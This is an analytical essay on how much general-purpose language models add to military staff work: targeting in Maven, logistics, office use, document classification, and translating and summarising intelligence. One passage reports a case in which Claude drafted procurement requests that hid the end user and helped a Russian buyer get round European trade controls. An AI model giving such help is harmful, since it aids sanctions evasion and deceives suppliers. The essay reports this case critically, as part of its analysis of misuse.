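# Where general-purpose language models add military capability, and whether usage policies draw the line in the right place

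## What language models do in a military staff, and how to measure what they add

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of writing how text tends to continue. General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also learn from computer code and often from images, and their makers sell the same model to law firms, schools and defence ministries. Armed forces and intelligence services now use these models for office work, reading intelligence and planning, and in the software they use to choose targets. Hackers and armed groups use them too. The companies publish rules on what customers may do, and in 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's rules led the US Department of Defense to replace Claude with rival models.

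The harm such rules can prevent depends on how much the models add to what a military could do without them. This contribution varies greatly between staff tasks.

### The work of a staff

The commander of any sizeable unit has a staff of officers who collect information, work out options, write orders and check that units carry them out. The US Army numbers its staff sections. According to USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, section 1 handles personnel, section 2 intelligence, section 3 plans, operations and training, and section 4 supply. A letter before the number shows the unit's level. A battalion's intelligence officer works in the S2, while the intelligence officer of a division, which a general commands, works in the G2.

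Staff sections exchange mostly text and tables. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that somebody at nearly every command they visited or spoke with joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system.

An air campaign shows how the staff sections fit together. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the process, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist. The commander asks for options. The intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. The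 plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff writes daily orders for the air units.

Targets that turn up at short notice go through a quicker sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the "target" step, the staff chooses a weapon and obtains approval. A unit then engages the target, and somebody assesses the result. The same six steps apply to nonlethal action such as information operations, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. The first three steps depend mostly on sensors. Reading, comparing and writing matter more in the "target" and "assess" steps, and more still in the slower planning around the chain, so one would expect a language model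 to help there.

### Software that people confuse with language models

Press reports tend to call all the software in this process "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues against that habit and for judging particular systems instead. That advice is sound here because the different kinds of software take different inputs and fail in different ways.

Image recognition takes a picture and returns a label. The example classifier in *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman 2026) returns "jeep", "truck", "tank", the name of another vehicle on a fixed list, or nothing. Optimisation software searches possible schedules for one that satisfies a set of constraints. FedEx and UPS use it to plan deliveries, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Air Force to use it in much the same way to assign aircraft to targets. Data integration, which need not involve machine learning, connects databases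 that use incompatible formats, so that one screen can show what used to be spread across several.

A language model takes in a request and text, sometimes with images or code, and produces text such as a summary, a translation, a draft order or software. Its characteristic failure is hallucination, a wrong answer that reads as fluently as a right one. Grossman and Goldman regard hallucination as a natural consequence of how developers build the models.

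Agents make these distinctions less clear. An agent is a language model that can operate other software over several steps. An officer might type a question, and the agent might query a database, run a scheduling program and write up the result. The quality of that schedule still comes from the scheduling program, but the model lets the officer use the program without knowing how to run it.

### Where the model sits in Maven Smart System

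Maven Smart System is the US military's main decision support system, meaning software that gathers data and offers options or rankings to the people who decide. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over the work. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

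The fullest public description of the Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven's core is a shared map, and neither the map nor the targeting process described below requires a language model. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. When an operator selects one, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result on the same system.

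The language model sits in the top layer, which Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool in that layer, Maven Threads, lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Another, Agent Studio, provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools, and a third, Maven Logic, lets staff build small functions around a language model without writing code. A language model also helps users search a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies. NDTV describes a Palantir demonstration in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual activity in radar or satellite images. The analyst asks a chatbot what unit this might be, and it answers that the equipment suggests an armoured battalion. When asked for ways to respond, it drafts several, including an airstrike and long-range artillery. The demonstration is evidence of the system's design,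 but staffs may use it differently in practice.

Defense One concludes that Claude was a non-essential add-on to Maven. The components that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Claude helped to synchronise the other modules but did not itself recommend targets. The first reason is solid, but the second is weaker. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. A summary of those detections affects which of them an analyst opens, whether or not anyone calls it a recommendation.

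### Marginal value and uplift

The marginal value of a model is what a user achieves with it minus what the same user would achieve with the best available alternative. When the use is harmful, the marginal harm is the damage to people with the model minus the damage with that alternative. Both are hard to measure, mainly because people tend to compare the model with nothing, even though a staff that loses its language model still has other ways to do its work.

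A military staff has several alternatives to a particular company's language model. It can add people, but this helps a large headquarters less than one might expect, because every new officer has to coordinate with the others. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) describes the result of two centuries of growth as "diminishing marginal returns". The staff can also use older software, which may work just as well for documents in a rigid format. Its other options are a rival company's model or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

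The comparison with a rival model has had something close to a test. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. If that is right, Claude's marginal value over its competitors inside Maven was about zero. That value measures what a military loses when one company refuses to supply it. The marginal value of having some language model there could still be large, and it measures what a military would lose if every company refused, less whatever open-weight models could replace.

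Uplift is the gain that a model gives a particular actor, and it comes in three forms. Speed means doing the same work in less time. Scale means doing more of the same work, such as reading every intercepted message instead of a sample. Depth means doing work that the actor could not do before, or could not do nearly as well. The uplift from a model depends on what the actor could use instead. A model that translates Farsi adds some speed to an agency with two hundred linguists, but it gives a militia with no linguists an ability it lacked.

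Estimates of uplift easily go wrong, as one official's account to Vincent illustrates. With a paid Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The government platform, GenAI.mil, also offers frontier models, but the official missed being able to build agents and give the model access to the inbox. If the account is accurate, most of this twelvefold gain came from connecting a model to the work, and little came from the choice of model.

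### The bottleneck

A process made of successive steps takes as long as all of them together, so making one step faster helps only in proportion to the time that the step used to take. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that the tool accelerates and s is the factor by which it accelerates that share.

A hypothetical staff process takes 10 hours, with 6 spent on reading and drafting and 4 on meetings, approvals and waiting. If a language model makes the reading and drafting 10 times faster, those 6 hours shrink to 0.6 and the other 4 stay the same. The process then takes 4.6 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the model read and wrote instantly, the process would still take 4 hours, so speeding up the reading and drafting can make it at most 2.5 times faster.

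If the same 10 hours come after 90 hours of collecting data from unconnected systems, the model still saves 5.4 hours, but the total falls only from 100 hours to 94.6, which hardly anyone would notice. This is closer to the situation before Maven. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff once spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Data integration removed much of that burden, which raised the value of a language model because reading and drafting now make up a larger share of the remaining work. Any attempt to divide the credit between data integration and language models has to account for this dependence.

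US doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, from the commander's guidance to the start of flying. Target development takes 24 of those hours and matching weapons and aircraft to targets takes 30, with some overlap. Writing and sending out the orders takes 6. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend shared data for target development and scheduling software like that of delivery companies for allocating aircraft. They see a possible place for generative models in the special instructions, which aircrews read as ordinary prose. Even if a language model eliminated the 6 hours of order-writing, the cycle would drop from 72 hours to 66, a 9 percent gain in speed.

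The formula can also be used to check claims. In Manson's book on Project Maven, an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Even an infinitely fast model could make the whole process five times faster only if the work it sped up had taken at least 80 percent of the time. So either reading and writing took more than 80 percent of the time that remained after computer vision, which is hard to reconcile with the time needed for approvals and legal review, or the official meant a single step. The second seems more likely.

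Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It treats steps as sequential, but staffs do many things in parallel, and speeding up a step that nobody is waiting for saves no time. It also assumes that the tool creates no new work. If officers in the 10-hour example need 2 hours to check the model's drafts, the process takes 6.6 hours and the speedup drops to 1.5 times. A staff in a hurry can save those 2 hours by not checking, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the risk that people will cross-check less because they believe the system has already done it.

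### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on military language models varies widely in quality. For judging how much a model adds, it ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

A controlled trial gives comparable officers the same task, randomly assigns some to use the model and the rest to use the best alternative, and compares their time and errors. It is the only design that directly measures what the model adds over that alternative. But the officers work on an invented problem while rested and out of danger, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

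In military experiments, real units use real software in an exercise, usually without a control group. The best-known result comes from one of these. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed participants and observed one development exercise. The comparison is between an exercise and a war two decades earlier, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed. The date is a bigger problem for citing the figure as evidence for language models, because the corps reached that level by 2022, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The figure is decent evidence for data integration and image recognition,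 but it has no bearing on language models.

The next method is simulated testing, in which researchers give a model a task and judge the output. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show what a model can do but not how a staff would use it. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, and had it summarise a handbook and a mission report. It summarised them well, but it gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day. Such results become outdated quickly, and those from a model this old are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

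A record of misuse is a developer's account of what a customer did in breach of its rules. Unlike a trial, it can establish that a use happened and what the model supplied. It covers only people the company caught on its own service, and it seldom shows what they would have managed without the model. Anthropic is the source of much of this material and also a party to the dispute over military limits. Its logs are good evidence of what users asked for, but its judgments of how dangerous those requests were call for more caution.

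Official statements are useful for dates and for how widely a system is used, but they are poor evidence of what caused a result. When the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, the figure covers the whole system and the forces behind it. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes such results to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence and coordinating operations, and to the many people who keep the process running.

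Vendor claims rank last as evidence, except where they describe what a product is meant to do. In October 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That fits Michael's account, but both men had reasons to play down the effect of the change. Palantir sells the platform into which the models plug, and it benefits if customers see the models as interchangeable. Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic. Neither Sankar nor Michael published a measurement.

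## Supply, maintenance, procurement and office work

When an army speeds up its targeting, its artillery runs out of ammunition sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect Maven to have this effect, so they chose ammunition resupply as one of their two case studies of decision support outside targeting. The software they describe does not exist yet, so the gains they expect are projections, but they break a supply task into steps small enough to show where a language model would help.

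### Ammunition resupply

The Army's process has four steps. First, the staff forecasts how much ammunition the artillery will need, based on the planned targets, the pace of operations and what the enemy is doing. Second, each firing unit sends a report, the LOGSTAT, on what it has on hand, what it has used and what it expects to need over the next one to three days. The LOGSTAT also covers fuel and maintenance, and it has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Third, logistics staff check the units' figures, find out what the depots and supply points can provide, and write the order. Fourth, they plan the delivery, which means finding trucks, crews and a passable road, and coordinating with the supply point, the receiving unit and any commander whose ground the convoy will cross. They coordinate mostly by voice, email and chat.

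The sum behind the order is simple:

order = expected use − rounds on hand − rounds already on the way

Suppose a battery expects to fire 300 rounds a day for three days. Yesterday's LOGSTAT showed 400 rounds on hand and nothing on the way, so the staff orders 500. But the battery has fired 300 rounds since it sent the report. It now holds 100 and needs 800 more, so the order is a full day's firing short. Better truck routing or a better-written order would not fix the shortfall.

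Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe what software could do at each step, all of which is database work and arithmetic. Maven already holds the planned targets, which are most of the data the forecast needs. For the second step, an Army software team is building a digital replacement for the LOGSTAT, and feeding it into Maven would show each unit's stocks alongside its planned fires. If depots and transport units supplied the same kind of data, Maven could keep an up-to-date draft order for a commander to review and send.

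The fourth step is to assign loads to trucks and choose routes so that everything arrives on time and no truck is overloaded. Parcel companies solve this optimisation problem every day, and a routing program can do it in minutes and redo it when a road closes. Army convoys may also have to travel off-road or under fire, so the Army needs a live map of the routes a convoy could use and survive, which its engineers are working on. A language model is a poor substitute for the routing program because it can write a convincing plan that overloads a truck.

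That leaves a smaller job for the language model. In the second step, it could extract stock figures from a chat message or a slide, and in the fourth it could explain to an officer why the program chose the longer road. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to limit such models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents that the Army can release to partner nations. If the model misreads a digit while extracting figures, the error goes straight into an order that looks normal.

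It is hard to say how much time this would save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that planners now spend "countless hours" on delivery plans, but they do not estimate how much of the time between a request and a delivery goes into planning. Faster planning would get shells to the guns much sooner only if planning, rather than loading and driving, is the slow part. In that case the guns could sustain a rate of fire that their supply does not now allow, and software that only plans deliveries would add to the army's firepower.

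### Data in slides and spreadsheets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the software is the easier part, because private companies already run similar programs at the same scale. The main obstacle is getting the data. Ammunition counts, truck availability and drivers' rosters all exist somewhere in the force, but often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit formats differently. Units tend to treat these files as local administrative records, and the files' owners worry that outsiders will misread the data or find mistakes in it.

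The Pentagon has long known about this problem. Its 2006 defence review called for common data standards, and later directives repeated the demand, most recently a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026. Headquarters now share intelligence and the positions of friendly units in near real time, but mostly don't share data on stocks of ammunition, trucks and repair parts that way.

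A language model might get around part of the obstacle, because it can combine spreadsheets with different layouts into one table, whereas older software needs every unit to use the same template. This is probably the most useful thing it could do in military supply. But it can't include data that owners refuse to share, and the table will be out of date if the spreadsheets are.

Maintenance data has the same gaps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a planner who needs to know at the last minute which versions of the Tomahawk missile are in a ship's working launch cells, after the ship reports that half its cells are out of order. A language model can turn that question into a database search, but the search can answer it only if the ship's records are in the database.

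Predicting when an engine part will fail is a different task, which calls for a statistical model trained on sensor readings and repair histories. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from an Indian defence think tank, lists maintenance prediction among the ways militaries already use language models, along with routing and staff rosters. But its source for the list is a 2023 United Nations report on military AI in general, so the list does not show that language models do any of these jobs.

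### GenAI.mil

The data problem affects office work less, because the person asking usually has the document and can upload it. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal for its staff that at first offered only Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, in versions that the department allows to handle sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic over contract limits. Officials intend to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks.

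The known uses are mostly routine. Staff draft job descriptions and reports to Congress, and build small assistants for repeated chores such as filling in travel forms. In June 2026 the portal took over the Pentagon's tool for searching more than 50,000 of its policy documents. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that month that the portal was for "the average employee" and not for the forces fighting under Central Command.

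Published counts of GenAI.mil's users disagree. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (the Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department) gave one million unique users after two months. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, which is roughly the number entitled to use it. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That figure was almost certainly everyone who had tried the portal, because in September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

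In the same week as Mazol's remarks, a higher figure also came out, which *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes to a top defence official. Both figures can be right only if the officials counted on different dates or in different ways.

How much people use the portal matters more than how many have tried it. The Pentagon's digital and AI office counted 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months (CDAO, 2026). Even 90 million prompts would average only 56 per user, or about two a week for someone who joined at the start. Half a million people use the portal nearly every day, so most of the others must use it very little.

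### Time saved in offices

The Pentagon claims large time savings but has published no measurements to support them. CDAO says that staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time, or five with a model's help. By Amdahl's law, that fortyfold gain is possible only if the model takes over at least 97.5 percent of the original work. Even if the model's part took no time, staff would have five hours to collect the papers, get the offices involved to agree on the contents, and check the draft.

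The British government has tested office assistants more carefully. In late 2024 its Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller evaluation over the same months and compared users with non-users on set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better and wrote emails very slightly faster, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and made more mistakes. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

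These trials tested 2024 software, and current models are far better with spreadsheets, so the poor spreadsheet result is out of date. The gap between self-reported and measured gains is more likely to last. People notice the minutes they save on a first draft more readily than the minutes they later spend correcting it, and half an hour saved in pieces over a day may not lead to any extra work. If British civil servants overestimated their savings, American officers probably do too. Until the Pentagon runs its own comparison, a saving of a few percent of the working day is a better guess for the average user than Michael's fortyfold gain, although savings on some tasks will be far larger.

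Much of this work does not need a frontier model. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told the conference where Mazol spoke that he was worried about computing capacity and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job. A small open-weight model can fill in a travel form, so for such chores any one company's best model adds almost nothing over the alternatives.

### Classifying documents

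In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot that extends the use of AI to more sensitive paperwork. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a memorandum from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg that calls for a small-scale deployment within six months. The pilot will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for "original" classification decisions, which determine for the first time whether a piece of information needs protection. Several hundred designated officials now make these decisions. In a notice about the system, the Air Force complained of outdated records, high error rates and frequent over-classification.

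The Pentagon has not said which AI models ACME will use. A language model would suit part of the job because it can compare a document with the written rules, propose a classification level, and give reasons for an official to check.

The main attraction of language models here is that they can review documents at scale. The department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. If a reviewer needed one minute per page, clearing it would take 2.3 million hours, or about 1,300 people working full time for a year. Few agencies would spend that much on old files, so without machine review the files would often go unreviewed. But a 1 percent error rate across the backlog would mean 1.4 million wrong decisions, and someone still has to scan the paper first.

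If the system classifies a page too highly, an ally may not get information it needs, and if it classifies a page too low, an adversary may learn about a capability or a plan. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to do much damage. But he still saw a risk that the system would misclassify something sensitive and share it without anyone noticing. Lawrence also reports that an adversary can piece together a secret from many released documents that are harmless individually. A system that judges each page separately would miss that risk.

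### The Russian procurement case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company labels GTG-27006, run by someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Most of the customer's requests were harmless when considered one at a time. The customer was trying to buy German-made magnetic-field sensors, several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The customer also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard, and was looking for computer and encryption systems on Russia's state purchasing platform.

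Claude's part was office work. It found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply the European goods, and it drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian that concealed who the goods were for. It also wrote specifications for Russian government tenders and calculated each intermediary's markup. The manager connected Claude to browser automation, which collected prices from sellers' websites for about 40 line items per tender, merged the purchasing spreadsheets and copied the results into project management software. Anthropic says this setup completely automated work that a procurement clerk would otherwise have done.

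Companies routinely ask suppliers for quotes and fill in tender documents. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane", and they are hard to catch with a usage policy written around weapons. But the account also included briefings Claude wrote for the manager's director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Claude mostly helped the manager work faster and at larger scale, by supplying cheap labour in three languages. It did not open a new way into the European market. At least one of the routes it explained was already in use, and Russian firms had been buying through third countries without its help. The added speed and scale matter for trade controls, which work partly by making forbidden goods slow and expensive to obtain, but buyers still have to find willing sellers, make payments and get goods through customs. Unlike the Army's ammunition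 planners, the Russian manager needed only public price lists and the bureau's own spreadsheets, so access to data was no obstacle.

There is less evidence of harm. Anthropic could not confirm that every end customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry, and the only sign of a delivery is that the manager described one order as already shipped. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitoring catches such customers. It banned the account, but the manager could hire a clerk or run an open-weight model instead, and either would draft emails and collate prices nearly as well as Claude did.

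## Reading, translating and summarising intelligence

Most intelligence staffs collect more than they can read. Language models are good at reading, so they probably add more here than in supply or office work, but their errors are also harder to catch. In *AI and expertise*, a paper from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service, because they cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. A commander who relies on a translated phone call therefore can't tell if the translation is wrong, and has to trust that somebody checked it.

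### One phone call through the intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual version, in which a commander asks a question, the service collects information, specialists process it into readable form, analysts assess it, and the service delivers an answer, which often prompts the next question.

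Suppose a commander asks whether the enemy will move its artillery across a river this week, and an antenna later picks up a call between two Arabic-speaking truck drivers. A language model can help with the tasking by breaking the commander's question into smaller ones, such as which bridges could carry the guns. The analyst has to check the list for gaps, because if it leaves out ferries, nobody will watch them. The model plays no part in intercepting the call. It can help collect public sources, because an agent can search news sites and databases in many languages, but the analyst then needs to know which sources it did not search.

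Once the service has the recording, a speech recognition program transcribes it in Arabic, and a language model or a dedicated translation program turns the Arabic into English. A linguist should compare the result with the recording, paying most attention to names, numbers, negations and slang. Next, a language model ranks the call against thousands of others, and somebody has to sample the calls it ranked low. The model then condenses the useful calls and reports into a paragraph with references, and the analyst opens each reference to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

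During assessment, the staff decides what the call means. The model can draft a judgment and list other explanations, for example that the trucks were empty. The analyst has to decide whether the drivers were in a position to know, and whether they suspected that someone was listening. The model can then shorten the assessment to a page and translate it for an ally. The analyst checks that the page still contains the doubts and does not reveal how the service obtained the call.

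### Translating intercepted calls

The fullest public account of commercial AI translating intercepts in a war is the Associated Press report *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). It reports that in March 2024 the Israeli military used nearly 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI technology as before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages that it gathers through mass surveillance. Staff can then compare this material with the military's own targeting systems. The officer also uses Azure for searches, such as finding a conversation between two people in a 50-page document.

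The 200-fold rise measures how much the military consumed, and its size depends on how little the military used before. It also combines different tools. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but not which models, and dedicated transcription and translation programs existed before large language models. The investigation establishes that commercial AI processed intercepts during a war, but not how much of that work a general-purpose language model did. Part of what the military bought was server capacity, since the war had strained its own servers.

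The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a longer version of the investigation, drew on six current and former members of the Israeli army and more than a dozen technology company employees, most of them anonymous. One intelligence officer reported seeing targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The officer also described a system that mistook a list of high school students for potential militants. The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review translated phone conversations used to identify targets. Both accounts can be true if that review sometimes fails. Nobody has published an error rate, and the journalists' sources said it is extremely hard to trace a mistake to AI when staff combine its output with so much other intelligence.

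Errors build up because one program works on the output of another. Suppose speech recognition and translation each get 95 percent of sentences right, and their errors are unrelated. About 90 percent of sentences would then come through both steps correctly, and only about 13 percent of 20-sentence calls would have no errors. Most of these errors would be harmless, but an officer who reads only the Hebrew can't tell which ones matter.

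Speech recognition can also add sentences that nobody said. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, sometimes does this, and that the invented text can include violent rhetoric. Such errors are especially serious in a system that searches calls for threats. The company data does not show whether the Israeli military used Whisper.

The Israeli review rule has a gap even if every officer follows it. It applies to calls that staff use to identify a target, so it can catch a mistranslation that makes an innocent call look suspicious. But if the translation garbles a caller's statement that a house has been empty of fighters for a month, and the call looks irrelevant as a result, no Arabic speaker reviews it, although it might have prevented a strike. Having people listen to every call would close the gap, but it would take up most of the time that the machines save.

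About three months after the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged its involvement in the war in what appeared to be its first public statement on the matter, Fortune reported. In September 2025 it disabled services to one unit of the Israeli military after a company review found that the unit was using its products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft gave surveillance as its reason, so the limit it enforced applied to an intelligence step well before any use of a weapon.

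### Sorting

The closest published test of sorting comes from computer security, where analysts read public reports about hacking and decide which ones deserve work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, built the test from the daily work of such analysts at a large technology company. For the sorting step, they had experts score 488 articles. They then asked four models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two that had extra training on security texts, to accept or reject each article and give it a priority. The models had strong recall and low precision:

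recall = relevant items selected / all relevant items

precision = relevant items selected / all items selected

The models kept most of the relevant articles, but also many that the experts would have discarded. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably more precise.

A model with low precision can still spare analysts much of their reading when most of the material is useless. If 50 of 10,000 daily messages matter, a model with 90 percent recall and 10 percent precision passes on 450, including 45 of the 50. Nine in ten of those 450 are still useless, but analysts have about 22 times less to read.

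The five messages that the model missed are the main problem. They lie among 9,550 rejected messages, and an analyst who reads a random sample of 500 of those will find none of the five on most days. A staff can easily measure the model's precision, because it reads what the model selects, but it can measure recall only by reading much of what the model rejected. An analyst with no model would miss most of the 50 for lack of time, so the model is a clear gain as long as nobody treats its failure to flag something as evidence that nothing is there.

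Sorting is also the use the US Marines have described most openly. During a deployment to the Pacific in 2024, officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used a tool from Vannevar Labs, a defence company founded by former CIA staff, to find every mention of the unit in foreign media. Capt. Kristin Enzenauer told reporters that commanders got a summary "probably biweekly", according to DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*. Other staff used a generative model to summarise situation reports on both classified and unclassified systems.

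Inside Telecom reports that Enzenauer called the old way of translating and summarising local news "way more time-consuming". Capt. Will Lowdon, who drafted daily intelligence reports with the same system, said staff still had to validate the sources. These are users' impressions, without a comparison group, but they are plausible. Missing an article about the public mood also does little damage.

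### Summaries and what they leave out

Nitzl and colleagues, three of them from the German armed forces' university in Munich and one from the AI company Aleph Alpha, ran something close to a controlled trial, randomly dividing 30 participants into a group with the AI tool deepCOM and a group without it. Everyone received the same 50 news articles and had to brief a military leader on the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search could not separate them.

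Participants answered questions, cited a source for each answer, and estimated how likely certain statements were. deepCOM could answer questions in ordinary language with references, summarise articles, and mark names, places and dates. Under time pressure, the group with deepCOM produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Its members were no more confident in their sources than the other participants.

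The trial had only thirty participants and compared deepCOM with keyword search, which is usually all that military analysts have. It therefore measures the value of having some language model, not the value of deepCOM in particular. It is still stronger evidence than the Marines' impressions.

A summary of the same attack could hide a disagreement. The American, British, French and German governments held that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town. Syria, Russia and Iran held that it had dropped conventional bombs, which hit an insurgent store of the gas. A summary stating that people died of sarin after an air strike would be true on both accounts, but it would omit the dispute over whether the air force dropped the sarin, which a commander choosing a response would need to know about. Nitzl and colleagues name ambiguous and contradictory information as a limit of AI in this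 work.

They also found that, under some settings, deepCOM's summaries added too much knowledge from the model's training data. Even a correct addition may do harm, because the reader assumes it comes from the article and cannot tell from the text if it is out of date. Summaries can also obscure how reliable the sources are. If five newspapers repeat one agency's claim, a model may write that several sources report it, which makes a single report look independently confirmed.

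One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The analyst can trace an answer to a passage, but still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the answer. US Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, free of political considerations and traceable to its sources. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing poses as an open research question how to verify that a model's summaries meet these standards.

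Published tests suggest that the question is still open. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, requires a finished report to make its claims traceable, calibrate its confidence, show where sources disagree, and be reviewed by an analyst. None of the papers it covered demonstrated a language model system that met all four requirements, though such papers lag behind current models.

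The pattern of errors may last longer than the error rates. In the drafting part of their test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to extract 1,310 technical traces of attacks, such as file hashes and internet addresses, and to match attackers' behaviour to 1,565 entries in a standard catalogue of techniques. All four models struggled with the catalogue but were notably better at writing a coherent account of how an attack happened. This is a problem for reviewers, because a good account makes the technical details beside it look more trustworthy than they are.

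*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) is closer to what an intelligence analyst reads every day. It contains 415 geopolitical and strategic reports and 5,525 questions with answers based on them. Such a test can show whether a system finds the right passage and answers from it, a narrower skill than deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe.

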